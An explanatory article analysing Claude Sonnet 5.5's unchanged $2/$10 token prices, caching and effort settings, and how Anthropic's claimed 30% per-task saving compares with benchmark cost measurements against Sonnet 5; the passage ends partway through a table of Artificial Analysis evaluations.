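# Claude Sonnet 5.5: speed, token use and cost per task at an unchanged $2/$10 price

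## What Anthropic announced and how a Claude bill adds up

Claude Sonnet 5.5 is a large language model, a program that reads text and images and writes text in reply. The AI company Anthropic released it on 28 September 2026 as the successor to Claude Sonnet 5. Developers pay by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word, and at launch the rates were the same as for Sonnet 5. Anthropic says most work nonetheless costs less on the new model because it needs fewer tokens.

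Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range model. Six days before Sonnet 5.5, the company released the larger Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) presents it as a "faster, lower-cost complement" to Opus 5.5, with Opus for complex work that needs careful judgment and Sonnet for well-defined everyday tasks such as fixing bugs or making documents, slides and spreadsheets. Reuters' *Anthropic Rolls Out Second Claude 5.5 Model As It Builds Toward IPO* (2026) reports that the company was widening its product line ahead of a planned stock market listing.

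### The claims as worded

Anthropic says Sonnet 5.5 is "priced the same as Sonnet 5", "runs 30%+ faster" and "costs up to 30% less for most work". Further down the page, it restates the cost claim as "up to 30% less per task" in its own testing.

Anthropic gives the speed gain as a minimum ("30%+") and the cost saving as a maximum ("up to 30%"), not an average. A 20% speed gain would therefore contradict the announcement, but a task that costs 5% less would not.

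Anthropic's longer wording of the speed claim is that the model "generates outputs 30%+ faster", which describes output speed, the number of tokens per second once the model has begun to write. *Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets faster without a price hike* (Pogorelec, 2026) paraphrased this as responding more than 30% faster, which a reader could easily take to mean a shorter wait. Time per task, from the request to the finished work, also depends on how much the model writes and how many steps it takes, so a model that writes 30% faster but twice as much will usually finish later.

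### From a request to a bill

Developers use Claude through an API, an interface that lets one program send text to another and get an answer back. If a developer wants Claude to fix a bug, her program sends input tokens containing instructions, a description of the fault and perhaps part of the code. The model responds with output tokens. Some of these are usually reasoning tokens, in which it works through the problem before or between its visible answers. Reasoning tokens cost the same as other output tokens, which on Sonnet 5.5 is five times the price of input tokens.

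The model cannot open a file by itself, so it writes a tool call, which is a request for the developer's program to do something such as read a file or run the tests. The program then sends the result back as new input. A turn is one cycle in which the model reads the conversation so far and then replies or calls a tool. A simple question takes one turn, while a coding agent, which is a program that lets the model keep calling tools until the job is done, can take hundreds.

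Anthropic's *Make long-running agents faster with message threads* (2026) explains that every request from an agent ordinarily resends all earlier messages and tool results. The feature Anthropic introduced there, in November 2026, lets a program send only what is new, which shortens the wait before Claude starts to answer. It does not lower the bill, because Claude still reads the full conversation on every turn, including on turn 40 a file it opened on turn 2.

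Caching makes this affordable because Anthropic stores text that a program has already sent and charges much less when the model processes it again. Storing the text, called a cache write, costs 1.25 times the input price if it is kept for five minutes and 2 times if it is kept for an hour. Reusing it, called a cache read, costs 0.1 times the input price on most models.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, the model's page in the developer documentation, gives the launch prices:

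| Kind of token | Price per million |
|---|---|
| Input, not cached | $2.00 |
| Cache write, five minutes | $2.50 |
| Cache write, one hour | $4.00 |
| Cache read | $0.20 |
| Output, including reasoning | $10.00 |
| Batch jobs | half price on input and output |

Batch jobs are requests that a developer submits together and does not need answered at once.

A five-minute cache write saves money the first time the model reuses the text. The write and one read together cost 1.35 times the input price (1.25 for the write and 0.1 for the read), while sending the text twice without a cache costs 2 times the input price. A one-hour write needs two reuses to save money.

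On 7 October 2026, Anthropic halved one price on this list, the one for Sonnet 5.5's cache reads (*Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026). The new price is $0.10 per million tokens, according to *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026). The calculations below use the launch price of $0.20 unless they mention the cut, because Anthropic made its 30% claim under that price.

### The formula

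The cost of a task is the sum, over all its turns, of each kind of token times its price. With five-minute caching, and counting in millions of tokens:

cost per task = Σ over turns (2.00 × uncached input + 2.50 × cache writes + 0.20 × cache reads + 10.00 × output)

Because the four prices are unchanged, Sonnet 5.5 can only be cheaper than Sonnet 5 by taking fewer turns, reading less text on each turn, or writing less.

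A task might start with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each turn then adds 3,000 tokens, 500 written by the model and 2,500 from tool results. The model reads 20,000 tokens on turn 1, 23,000 on turn 2 and 47,000 on turn 10. Over ten turns it reads 335,000 tokens, though only 47,000 of them are distinct. If it finishes in five turns, it reads 130,000.

Assume that the developer's program caches everything and that no two turns are more than five minutes apart. The bills are then as follows.

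| | Ten turns | Cost | Five turns | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes (text read for the first time) | 47,000 | 11.75¢ | 32,000 | 8.00¢ | 3.75¢ |
| Cache reads (text read again) | 288,000 | 5.76¢ | 98,000 | 1.96¢ | 3.80¢ |
| Output | 5,000 | 5.00¢ | 2,500 | 2.50¢ | 2.50¢ |
| Total | | 22.51¢ | | 12.46¢ | 10.05¢ |

Halving the number of turns cuts the bill by 45%. A quarter of that saving comes from writing less, 38% from re-reading less context, and 37% from taking in less new material, mostly the results of tool calls that the shorter run doesn't make. Saving about 30% takes a smaller reduction, since finishing in seven turns instead of ten would save 28%.

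Without caching, the same task would cost 72 cents in ten turns and 28.5 cents in five. Re-reading would then make up 87% of the saving and output only 6%. Taking five turns instead of ten avoids re-reading 190,000 tokens with or without caching, but those tokens cost ten times as much at the full input price. Two developers who run the same model on the same job can therefore see quite different percentages, depending on whether they use caching.

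Halving the number of turns saves more than halving the length of each answer. If the model still took ten turns but wrote 250 tokens on each instead of 500, the cached bill would fall by 14%, to 19.3 cents. A model that finished in five turns could write about 2,140 tokens on each, more than double the total output of the original ten-turn run, before it cost as much as that run. Extra thinking can therefore lower the bill despite adding output tokens, provided that it saves enough turns.

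Pauses between turns can also raise the bill. If the developer goes to lunch after turn 5 of the ten-turn run, the five-minute cache expires, and turn 6 has to store 32,000 tokens again instead of reading them back at the lower cached price. That adds 7.4 cents, about a third of the whole bill, even though the model does the same work.

Anthropic says that its October price cut, which halved the cache-read price, makes most agentic work around 20% cheaper. That implies cache reads made up around 40% of a typical bill. In the ten-turn example they make up 26%, so the cut lowers the bill by only 13%. The share reaches 40% at about 22 turns. If Anthropic's figure is right, typical agentic work is longer than this example or carries more context, and the number of turns has a larger effect on its cost.

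### Effort

Developers can influence most of these quantities with a setting called effort, which runs from low through medium, high and xhigh to max. Anthropic's *Claude Code effort level and model selection*, a July 2026 guide to the company's coding agent, describes effort as controlling not just thinking time but also how many files the model reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before it checks back with the user. Raising effort can therefore increase every term in the formula, but it can also lower the bill if thinking longer at the start helps the model avoid a string of failed attempts.

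More effort does not always produce better work. *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026) quotes a September post from Anthropic, which warns that effort "can be miscalibrated in either direction". Too much effort keeps the model deliberating after the evidence has run out, which adds cost and can make the answer worse, while too little stops it before it has enough evidence. Saxton ran one mid-tier model 18 times on two small tasks, at low, medium and high effort, and every run got full marks. High effort took about 50% longer than low on a coding task and about a third longer on a set of maths problems. He measured time rather than cost, and notes that tasks this small cannot show where effort helps.

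Anthropic lists the default effort level on the Claude Platform, where developers use the API, as high for Sonnet 5.5 and medium for Opus 5.5. A developer who compares the two models without changing the setting is therefore comparing them at different effort levels. Pogorelec reports that Sonnet 5.5 defaults to medium in Claude Code and in Anthropic's apps. Anthropic's comparison table has no row for Sonnet 5, so a developer who wants to know how the upgrade affects a bill should set effort explicitly on both models. Otherwise, a difference caused by the default settings could be mistaken for a difference between the models.

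### Three meanings of "cost"

Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs the same per token as Sonnet 5 and up to 30% less per task. The cost per token is the listed price, while the cost per task is the total bill for one attempt, including all turns and all kinds of token.

A model with higher token prices can also cost about the same per task. Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Sonnet 5.5 for input, output and cache writes, though at launch cache reads cost $0.20 for both. At those prices, the example task would cost 23.0 cents if Opus 5.5 took five turns and 22.5 cents if Sonnet 5.5 took ten. Pogorelec reports that in Anthropic's benchmarks, Sonnet 5.5 costs less per task than Opus 5.5 at lower effort settings, while at higher settings it can reach comparable results at a similar cost.

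Cost per solved task is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. If the ten-turn run succeeds nine times in ten, each success costs 25.0 cents. The five-turn run, at 12.5 cents an attempt, costs less per success if it succeeds more than half the time. This calculation somewhat understates the cost of unreliable models because it assumes that noticing a failure costs nothing and that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. A model that misunderstood a task once may well do so again.

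Willison (2026), in *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, gives an extreme case from launch day, when he asked the model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, an image format written as text. At max effort, the model spent all 128,000 tokens it can write in one reply on thinking and produced no image, which cost $1.28. At xhigh effort, it drew a good pelican in 41 seconds for 5.74 cents. The price per token was the same, but the failed attempt cost 22 times as much. Because it solved nothing, its cost per solved task has no finite value. Willison ran one prompt once at each of these settings, so the result is weak evidence of how often max effort fails.

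Success rates could also make the 30% figure too low. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on coding tasks in a command-line terminal, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% and Sonnet 5 scored 10.3%. Even if an attempt cost the same on both models, a solved task would cost about a seventh as much on Sonnet 5.5. That applies only to work that Sonnet 5 usually failed. On routine jobs that both models complete nearly every time, success rates make little difference, so cost per task is the figure to compare.

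Sonnet 5.5 used 128,000 output tokens on a drawing for Willison without producing it, although Anthropic says the model typically needs far fewer tokens than Sonnet 5 for the same work. The model's token use can vary widely with the job and the settings. Whether the bill falls at unchanged prices therefore depends on the number of turns, context, caching, effort and whether the task succeeds.

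## How Sonnet 5 came to cost $2 and $10, and what it cost to use

Anthropic compares Sonnet 5.5 with Sonnet 5, which came out three months earlier, on 30 June 2026. Sonnet 5's price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens was at first a temporary offer. The model also divided text into tokens differently from earlier Sonnet models.

### From $3/$15 to $2/$10

Sonnet 4.6, the model before Sonnet 5, cost $3 for input and $15 for output, the same as Sonnet 4.5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic promises ‘Opus-level’ reasoning with new Claude Sonnet 4.6 model*. On launch day, Willison's *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic had kept $3/$15 as Sonnet 5's standard price but would charge $2/$10 until 31 August. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 5 came close to the larger Opus 4.8 at a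 lower price.

Anthropic cancelled the increase to $3/$15 due on 1 September and made $2/$10 permanent, according to a note dated 10 August at the end of its launch announcement, *Claude Sonnet 5*. It also updated the prices in the body of the announcement, so a reader who skips the note would think $2/$10 had always been the standard price. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a price list effective 31 August, gives $2/$10 as Sonnet 5's list price, which under the document's terms cannot be a promotional price.

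The prices below are in dollars per million tokens, with cache writes at the five-minute rate.

| Model | Input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 0.30 | 15.00 |
| Sonnet 5, as planned from 1 September | 3.00 | 3.75 | 0.30 | 15.00 |
| Sonnet 5, as charged | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| Sonnet 5.5, at launch | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| Sonnet 5.5, from 7 October | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
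| Opus 4.8 | 5.00 | 6.25 | 0.50 | 25.00 |

Every price for Sonnet 5 is two-thirds of the matching price for Sonnet 4.6. A job that used the same number of tokens on both models would cost a third less on Sonnet 5, whatever its mix of input and output tokens.

The October cut applies only to Sonnet 5.5, whose cache reads now cost half as much as Sonnet 5's, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*.

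If Anthropic had gone ahead with the September increase, it could have presented Sonnet 5.5 four weeks later as a one-third price cut, although customers would have paid the same for Sonnet 5.5 either way. A task that needed 30% fewer tokens of every kind would have cost 53% less than on Sonnet 5 at the increased price.

### More tokens for the same text

Sonnet 5's tokens are cheaper than Sonnet 4.6's, but the same text contains more of them. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, before the model reads it. A common word might be one token and a rare word three or four. Changing the vocabulary changes the number of tokens in the same text, and therefore the bill.

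Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* says the new tokenizer produces about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6's, depending on the content. Digital Trends' *Claude's Sonnet 5 is built to do more on its own* says it produces up to 35% more. Willison counted the tokens in a long Python file and in three translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The last two columns of this table apply the prices above to his counts.

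| Text | Sonnet 4.6 tokens | Sonnet 5 tokens | Ratio | Change in cost at $2/$10 | Change in cost at $3/$15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, English | 2,356 | 3,341 | 1.42 | −5% | +42% |
| Declaration, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,747 | 1.33 | −11% | +33% |
| Declaration, Chinese | 3,334 | 3,360 | 1.01 | −33% | +1% |
| Python code | 44,014 | 56,113 | 1.27 | −15% | +27% |

Chinese text gets almost the full one-third price cut, while English text gets very little of it. The English ratio also exceeds the supposed maximum of 1.35, though it comes from one short, formal document.

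A page of text that is 600 tokens on Sonnet 4.6 costs 0.18 cents as input. With 30% more tokens, the same page is 780 tokens on Sonnet 5 and costs 0.156 cents, a saving of 13%. At $3 per million tokens it would have cost 0.234 cents, 30% more than on Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 is cheaper for a given text as long as the new tokenizer produces less than 1.5 times as many tokens, which was true of all four of Willison's documents.

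On launch day, Willison called the new tokenizer "effectively a 30% price increase". That would have been right at $3/$15, but customers never paid that price for Sonnet 5.

Anthropic had already changed the tokenizer in its larger models with Opus 4.7. Willison's token counts for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 differ by only five or six tokens on every document, from 3,000 tokens to 56,000, so the two models probably use the same tokenizer. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* cites the developer Abhishek Ray, who found that Opus 4.7 used between 1.325 and 1.47 times as many tokens, and a community analysis of more than 483 submissions, which found 37.4% more tokens per request. If 37.4% is typical for Sonnet 5 too, the price cut from Sonnet 4.6 is about 8% for the same text, not 13%.

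The tokenizer also affects limits that Anthropic states in tokens. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 can both handle a million tokens at once, but the same text takes 30% more tokens on Sonnet 5, so it can handle about 23% less text.

Two other changes can make an upgrade from Sonnet 4.6 more expensive. Anthropic says Sonnet 4.6 did no separate reasoning unless a developer asked for it, while Sonnet 5 reasons by default. A developer who changed only the model's name would start paying for reasoning tokens, which could easily cost more than the 13% saved on text. Images can also cost more. According to Anthropic, a 2000 by 1500 pixel image takes about 2.5 times as many tokens on Sonnet 5.5 as on Sonnet 4.6. Even at the lower price per token, it costs about two-thirds more to read.

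Sonnet 5.5 keeps Sonnet 5's tokenizer, so token counts and output speeds in tokens per second are directly comparable between the two models. If Sonnet 5.5 uses fewer tokens on a task, it is processing or generating less text.

Effort settings are harder to compare. Anthropic says it recalibrated the levels for Sonnet 5.5, so a given level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as it did on Sonnet 5. Setting both models to high only avoids a difference in defaults. Anthropic advises developers to retest several levels when they switch.

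### What a task cost at launch

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines scores from several benchmarks into a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. It also reports the average cost of a task on the index. It worked with Anthropic to test Sonnet 5 before release and published the results on launch day.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that the model cost $2.29 per task at max effort. The Decoder's corresponding figures are about $1.20 for Sonnet 4.6 and $1.97 for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 therefore cost nearly twice as much per task as Sonnet 4.6 and 16% more than Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8 cost two-thirds more per token at the prices used in the test. Sonnet 5 scored 53 on the index, compared with 47 for Sonnet 4.6 and 56 for Opus 4.8.

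Artificial Analysis attributes the higher cost entirely to token use. Sonnet 5 used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6. On AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, two benchmarks of office work, it also took about three times as many turns.

The extra output accounts for only part of the increase. The test used the same prices for both Sonnet models, so 40% more output tokens would raise the output part of the bill by about 40%, but the whole bill rose by about 90%. Spending on input must therefore have risen by more than 90%. That fits the larger number of turns, since the model rereads the conversation on each one.

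Sonnet 5 may not have written much more text than Sonnet 4.6. If the tokenizer alone adds 30% to the count, 40% more output tokens is only about 8% more text. At the ratio Willison found for English, there would be no increase. The main change in the model's behaviour at max effort was probably the much larger number of steps it took, each of which added to its input.

The Decoder used these results to argue that Anthropic was hiding price increases behind unchanged token prices. However, the $2.29 figure assumes the $3/$15 price, which Anthropic later cancelled. At $2/$10, the same tokens cost $1.53, matching the figure in Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) for Sonnet 5 at max effort on 24 July. That article puts Opus 4.8 at $1.80, so Sonnet 5 was 15% cheaper per task at the price customers paid.

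The comparison with Sonnet 4.6 is more reliable. At $1.53 per task, Sonnet 5 still cost about 27% more than Sonnet 4.6, even though its price per token was one-third lower. Customers got a better model for the extra money, but anyone who looked only at the price list would have expected a smaller bill. The Decoder suggests that AI companies publish the cost of a standard task instead of relying on token prices. In September, Anthropic did make a claim about Sonnet 5.5's cost per task, but expressed it as a percentage of Sonnet 5's.

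Anthropic's August note gives no reason for cancelling the price increase. One possible reason is the release of Opus 5 on 24 July. Artificial Analysis measured Opus 5 at max effort at $2.03 per task, with a score of 61. At $3/$15, Sonnet 5 would have cost more per task than that while scoring 8 points lower. Even with Sonnet 5 at $2/$10, Opus 5 at high or xhigh effort could beat it for less money per task.

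### A costly baseline at high effort

Sonnet 5's cost depended heavily on the effort setting. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis found that it took around six times as many turns at max effort as at low. In its launch announcement, Anthropic singled out medium effort as the level where the model was much more cost-efficient than before. Anthropic also raised its usage limits to allow for the "higher token usage of higher effort levels".

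Later measurements show the same pattern across the whole index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Low)* reports a cost of $0.51 per task, 25 million output tokens for the full set of tests and a score of 24. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (High)* reports $1.79, 89 million tokens and a score of 32. Going from low to high effort multiplied the cost per task by 3.5 and raised the score by 8 points.

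These figures use a revised version of the Artificial Analysis index, so they are not comparable with the June and July results. Among other changes, the revision replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. Comparing results across versions would make Sonnet 5 appear to cost more at high effort ($1.79) than at max ($1.53), at the same token prices. A fair comparison with Sonnet 5.5 needs both models on the same version of the index.

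Sonnet 5 was so expensive at max effort that cutting its $1.53 cost by 30%, to $1.07, would make Sonnet 5.5 only about 11% cheaper than Sonnet 4.6, which cost $1.20. A 22% saving would only bring the cost back to Sonnet 4.6's level. Anthropic's 30% figure comes from its own tests rather than this index, so $1.07 is an illustration, not a prediction of what Sonnet 5.5 costs. A developer who upgrades directly from Sonnet 4.6 is unlikely to save 30%, and could pay more if her program sends many images or previously ran without reasoning.

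## How Anthropic measured the 30% saving per task

Anthropic says the 30% figure comes from its own testing. The benchmark results it published at the same time imply much larger savings. On one coding test, Sonnet 5.5 cost about 93% less per task than Sonnet 5. Both figures can be right because there are several ways to compare the models' costs.

### Three ways to compare cost

A model's cost and score both depend on the effort setting, so the saving depends on which settings are compared. A tester can run both models at the same effort, at the settings where their scores match, or at maximum effort. The invented figures below show how much the saving can vary with this choice.

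| Effort | Old model: cost | Old model: score | New model: cost | New model: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.20 | 40 | $0.10 | 55 |
| Medium | $0.50 | 50 | $0.35 | 65 |
| High | $1.00 | 55 | $0.80 | 72 |
| Max | $2.00 | 58 | $3.00 | 75 |

At medium effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs 30% less per task than the old model. At low effort, it scores 55, which the old model reaches only at high effort, so getting that score costs 90% less. At max effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs 50% more per task.

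The same-effort comparison suits a developer who plans to change only the model's name in her program. The same-score comparison is more useful if she is happy with the current quality and willing to adjust the effort setting. Comparing both models at max effort makes sense for someone who wants the best possible result and will pay for it.

### The benchmark results

The 93% saving comes from a coding test called FrontierCode. Pogorelec reports that, according to Anthropic, Sonnet 5.5 scored 10 points higher than Sonnet 5 at about one-fifteenth of the cost per task, with both models at high effort. Anthropic recalibrated the effort levels, so "high" means a different amount of thinking on each model, which may explain some of the gap. But Sonnet 5.5 scored higher and cost less, so it would be the better choice on this test however Anthropic had labelled the levels.

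Since the token prices were the same, Sonnet 5 must have used far more tokens. It would not have needed 15 times as many turns, because each extra turn makes the model reread a longer conversation. The ten-turn example task described earlier costs 22.5 cents with caching, and it would cost 15 times as much at about 83 turns. Sonnet 5 was prone to long runs at higher effort, so such a gap is plausible on a hard coding test.

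Anthropic also said that on several benchmarks, Sonnet 5.5 at low or medium effort beat Sonnet 5's best score at about a tenth of the cost, according to ITmedia NEWS's *Anthropic、「Claude Sonnet 5.5」公開 料金据え置きで30％以上高速化、タスク当たりコスト最大3割減* (2026). This is close to comparing the models' costs at the same score, although Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher.

The saving of about 90% applies to a developer who was running Sonnet 5 at the effort level that gave its best score. A developer who already used low effort, where Sonnet 5 cost far less, had much less to save.

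| Anthropic's claim | Effort, Sonnet 5.5 | Effort, Sonnet 5 | Score of Sonnet 5.5 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | High | High | 10 points higher | About 93% lower |
| Several benchmarks | Low or medium | Level with the best score | Higher | About 90% lower |
| "In our testing" | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Up to 30% lower |

None of these claims compares the two models at max effort, where Sonnet 5.5 looks less economical. Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5*, notes that the savings over Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's charts are at low and medium effort. At higher effort the two models cost a similar amount, so Sonnet 5.5 must be using considerably more tokens than Opus 5.5, because its token prices are lower.

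Aleinikov also points out that Sonnet 5.5 scored lower on FrontierCode at max effort than at xhigh. Willison's failed pelican drawing was also at max effort, and he had seen the same failure in Opus 5.5 six days earlier.

Some of Anthropic's most prominent results don't measure cost. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% at its highest effort setting. On GDPval-AA, which tests work from 44 occupations, Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,844, Opus 5.5 scored 1,846 and Sonnet 5 scored 1,449. These scores leave out how many tokens each model used, so they don't show that Sonnet 5.5 does the same work as Opus 5.5 for half the money.

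Models with equal benchmark scores may also differ in the quality of their work. According to ITmedia NEWS, Anthropic cautions that benchmarks measure only part of what a model can do. In tests by the company and by outsiders, Opus 5.5 remained clearly better than Sonnet 5.5 at complex, open-ended jobs that need sustained judgment. The same caution applies to comparisons between Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5.5 scores higher than Sonnet 5.

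Anthropic published similar charts when it launched Sonnet 5, comparing the model with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 at different effort levels on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, and OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) reports that Anthropic later corrected the BrowseComp numbers, and that the new ones put Sonnet 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8. The correction casts little doubt on the Sonnet 5.5 results, but it is a reason to want outside measurements as well.

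### Why 30% and not 90%

Taken literally, "up to 30% less per task" conflicts with the 93% saving on FrontierCode. The other version of the claim, "up to 30% less for most work", avoids the conflict because its maximum applies only to most work, so some tasks could save far more.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that the 30% figure describes ordinary jobs that both models can finish, while the benchmarks consist of hard problems on which Sonnet 5 kept going for a long time. If Sonnet 5 fixes a simple bug in six turns, its successor can save little, but if it spends 80 turns on a problem without making progress, a successor that finds the answer early can save nearly the whole cost. This is an inference from the numbers, as Anthropic has not explained the difference this way.

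In *Claude Sonnet 5.5 の「最大30%安い」は、手順のある仕事でだけ再現した*, the user suwa_nobu reports a test that reproduced the saving only on tasks with set steps. This gives some support to the idea that the saving depends on the kind of work.

If the explanation is right, Anthropic chose a fairly conservative headline figure. It could have advertised a 90% saving, which would have been accurate for some benchmarks but badly misleading for someone who uses the model to clean up spreadsheets.

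### What early testers noticed

Pogorelec reports that companies that tried Sonnet 5.5 before its release said it understood codebases quickly and grouped its tool calls into fewer steps. Both changes would reduce token use, and ITmedia NEWS adds that the companies linked the grouping to lower costs.

A model can group its tool calls without making fewer of them. If it needs to read three files, it can request them one at a time or all at once. It reads the same three files either way, but requesting them together means it rereads the conversation once instead of three times.

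The ten-turn example has nine tool calls, one on each turn before the final answer. Suppose the model instead makes three calls per turn and still writes 5,000 tokens in total.

| | Turns | Cost with caching | Saving | Cost without caching | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call per turn | 10 | 22.5¢ | | 72.0¢ | |
| Three tool calls per turn | 4 | 18.5¢ | 18% | 31.8¢ | 56% |
| All nine at once | 2 | 17.2¢ | 24% | 18.4¢ | 74% |

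With caching, even the most extreme grouping saves only 24%, because the model still has to read all the new material and write the same amount. A large drop in the number of steps can therefore reduce the cost by much less. To save 30% on this task, the model would also need to write less or read less, which fits Anthropic's explanation that Sonnet 5.5 "typically needs far fewer tokens to do the same work".

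One tester, David Loker, vice-president of AI at the code-review company CodeRabbit, said that Sonnet 5.5 spent "significantly fewer output tokens" than Sonnet 5 and no longer searched the web too often. In the example task, an unnecessary search on turn 2 that returned 5,000 tokens would cost 1.25 cents to store and another 0.7 cents to reread over the remaining seven turns, together about 9% of the original bill. That doesn't include any extra turn the search might need.

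Loker said CodeRabbit planned to move its simple and moderate reviews to Sonnet 5.5 immediately and more in the coming weeks. The decision is some evidence of a saving, because a company that reviews code at scale has good reason to watch its token bill. But he gave no figures, and Anthropic chose which testers to quote.

Dotson (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Sonnet 5.5 running 30% faster*, quotes another tester, Abhinay Kathuria of the customer-service software company Zendesk. Kathuria said that Sonnet 5.5 made fewer wrong decisions on hundreds of real support cases and processed tickets 20% faster than the Claude models Zendesk already used, which he did not name. He measured time rather than cost. Fewer wrong decisions could save money that isn't included in the cost per task, for example by reducing the number of reopened tickets.

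### "Up to" and "most work"

Anthropic reports a saving of "up to 30%", which doesn't establish the average saving. The average would be about 27% if the saving were between 25% and 30% on nearly every task, but it could be under 5% if the saving were 30% on one kind of task and almost nothing on the others.

It is also unclear whether the 30% maximum is the largest average saving for any kind of work or the largest saving on any single task. The first is more likely, because a single run can save almost any amount by chance and would be a poor basis for a claim. In that case, many individual tasks would save more than 30%.

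Some press coverage dropped the words "up to". Dotson wrote that the lower token use made the model "30% cheaper than the previous generation", which presents a maximum as a typical result. The week before, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) had put the saving for its larger model at 40% on "typical workloads", with no "up to". Anthropic was evidently willing to state a typical saving when it had one, so 30% may not be the typical saving for Sonnet 5.5.

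"Most work" is harder to interpret because it could mean most requests, most tokens or most of what customers spend, and these can be very different. Suppose a customer runs nine small jobs at 1 cent each and one long coding job at $1.00. If only the small jobs become 30% cheaper, nine-tenths of the jobs cost less, but the total bill falls by just 2.5%. If only the long job becomes 30% cheaper, the bill falls by 27.5%.

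There is no reason to expect a saving on tasks that fall back to Sonnet 5, because the older model does the work. Pogorelec reports that this happens with higher-risk cybersecurity tasks, and ITmedia NEWS says it also happens with some tasks related to developing advanced language models. Developers who use the API have to turn this fallback on.

### What would settle the question

An outsider would need to know which tasks Anthropic ran, at what effort, how many times, and how it counted the cost to check the 30% figure. Several of these choices could change the result by more than ten percentage points.

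Caching affects the measured saving. If Sonnet 5.5 finishes the example task in seven turns instead of ten, it saves 28% with caching and 39% without. Most agents use caching, so a test without it would overstate their saving. At the lower cache-read price that applies from 7 October, the seven-turn run costs 14.7 cents, 35% less than ten turns on Sonnet 5. Anthropic says the price cut takes another 20% off the cost of most agentic work, so a task that already cost 30% less at launch would cost 44% less in total.

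How failed attempts are counted matters even more on hard tasks. At the two models' success rates on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a 30% saving per attempt would be a 90% saving per solved task. A company could report either number as a saving "per task", although Anthropic's wording suggests it measured the cost per attempt.

Leaving out failures can also make a model look cheaper than it is. If one request in a hundred cost $1.28, like Willison's failed drawing, and the rest cost 5.74 cents, like his successful one, the average request would cost 6.96 cents. Counting these failures would reduce a 30% saving over the previous model to 15%, assuming the previous model had none. Such failures may be much rarer below max effort.

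The number of runs matters because the same model can take very different routes through the same task. Suppose the standard deviation of the cost per run is about equal to the average cost, which is plausible for agents, and a tester runs each model 100 times on randomly chosen tasks. A measured saving of 30% would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 47%. Running both models on the same tasks would narrow that range, as would more runs. Anthropic can afford thousands of runs, so chance is probably a smaller problem for its figure than for tests by individual users.

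Anthropic also has a better view of "most work" than anyone else, because it can see how many turns its customers' jobs take, how much context they carry and how often they use caching. It could build a set of test tasks that resembles this usage and run both models on it before release. Outside testers have to rely on public benchmarks, which tend to be harder than everyday work, or on a handful of their own jobs. A figure based on real usage could therefore be more relevant to ordinary customers than any public benchmark, though they can't verify it. Anthropic says only that the figure comes from "our testing", which could mean a sample like this or something much narrower.

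A developer can get around most of these unknowns by running a sample of her own past jobs on both models, counting every attempt and including the long jobs, which make up most of the bill. She should also try Sonnet 5.5 at both medium and high effort, since high is the API default but Anthropic's claim of a tenfold saving is for low and medium.

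## What Artificial Analysis found on its benchmark index

Artificial Analysis tested Sonnet 5.5 on the day of its release and reported a cost of $7.60 per task at max effort, about 50% more than Sonnet 5. Anthropic had announced cost savings of up to 30% the same day. Artificial Analysis ran hard benchmarks at an effort level that Anthropic's cost claims don't cover, and its averaging method gives long tasks a lot of weight.

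### The tests and the averages

The launch results come from version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists its ten evaluations:

| Evaluation | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Complete linked office tasks in multi-week projects with thousands of source files |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Produce work from a range of occupations |
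| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows in online business software |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete coding tasks in a command-line terminal |
| SciCode | Write scientific code |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard exam questions |
| GDP.pdf | Answer professional questions about long PDF documents |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without making things up |
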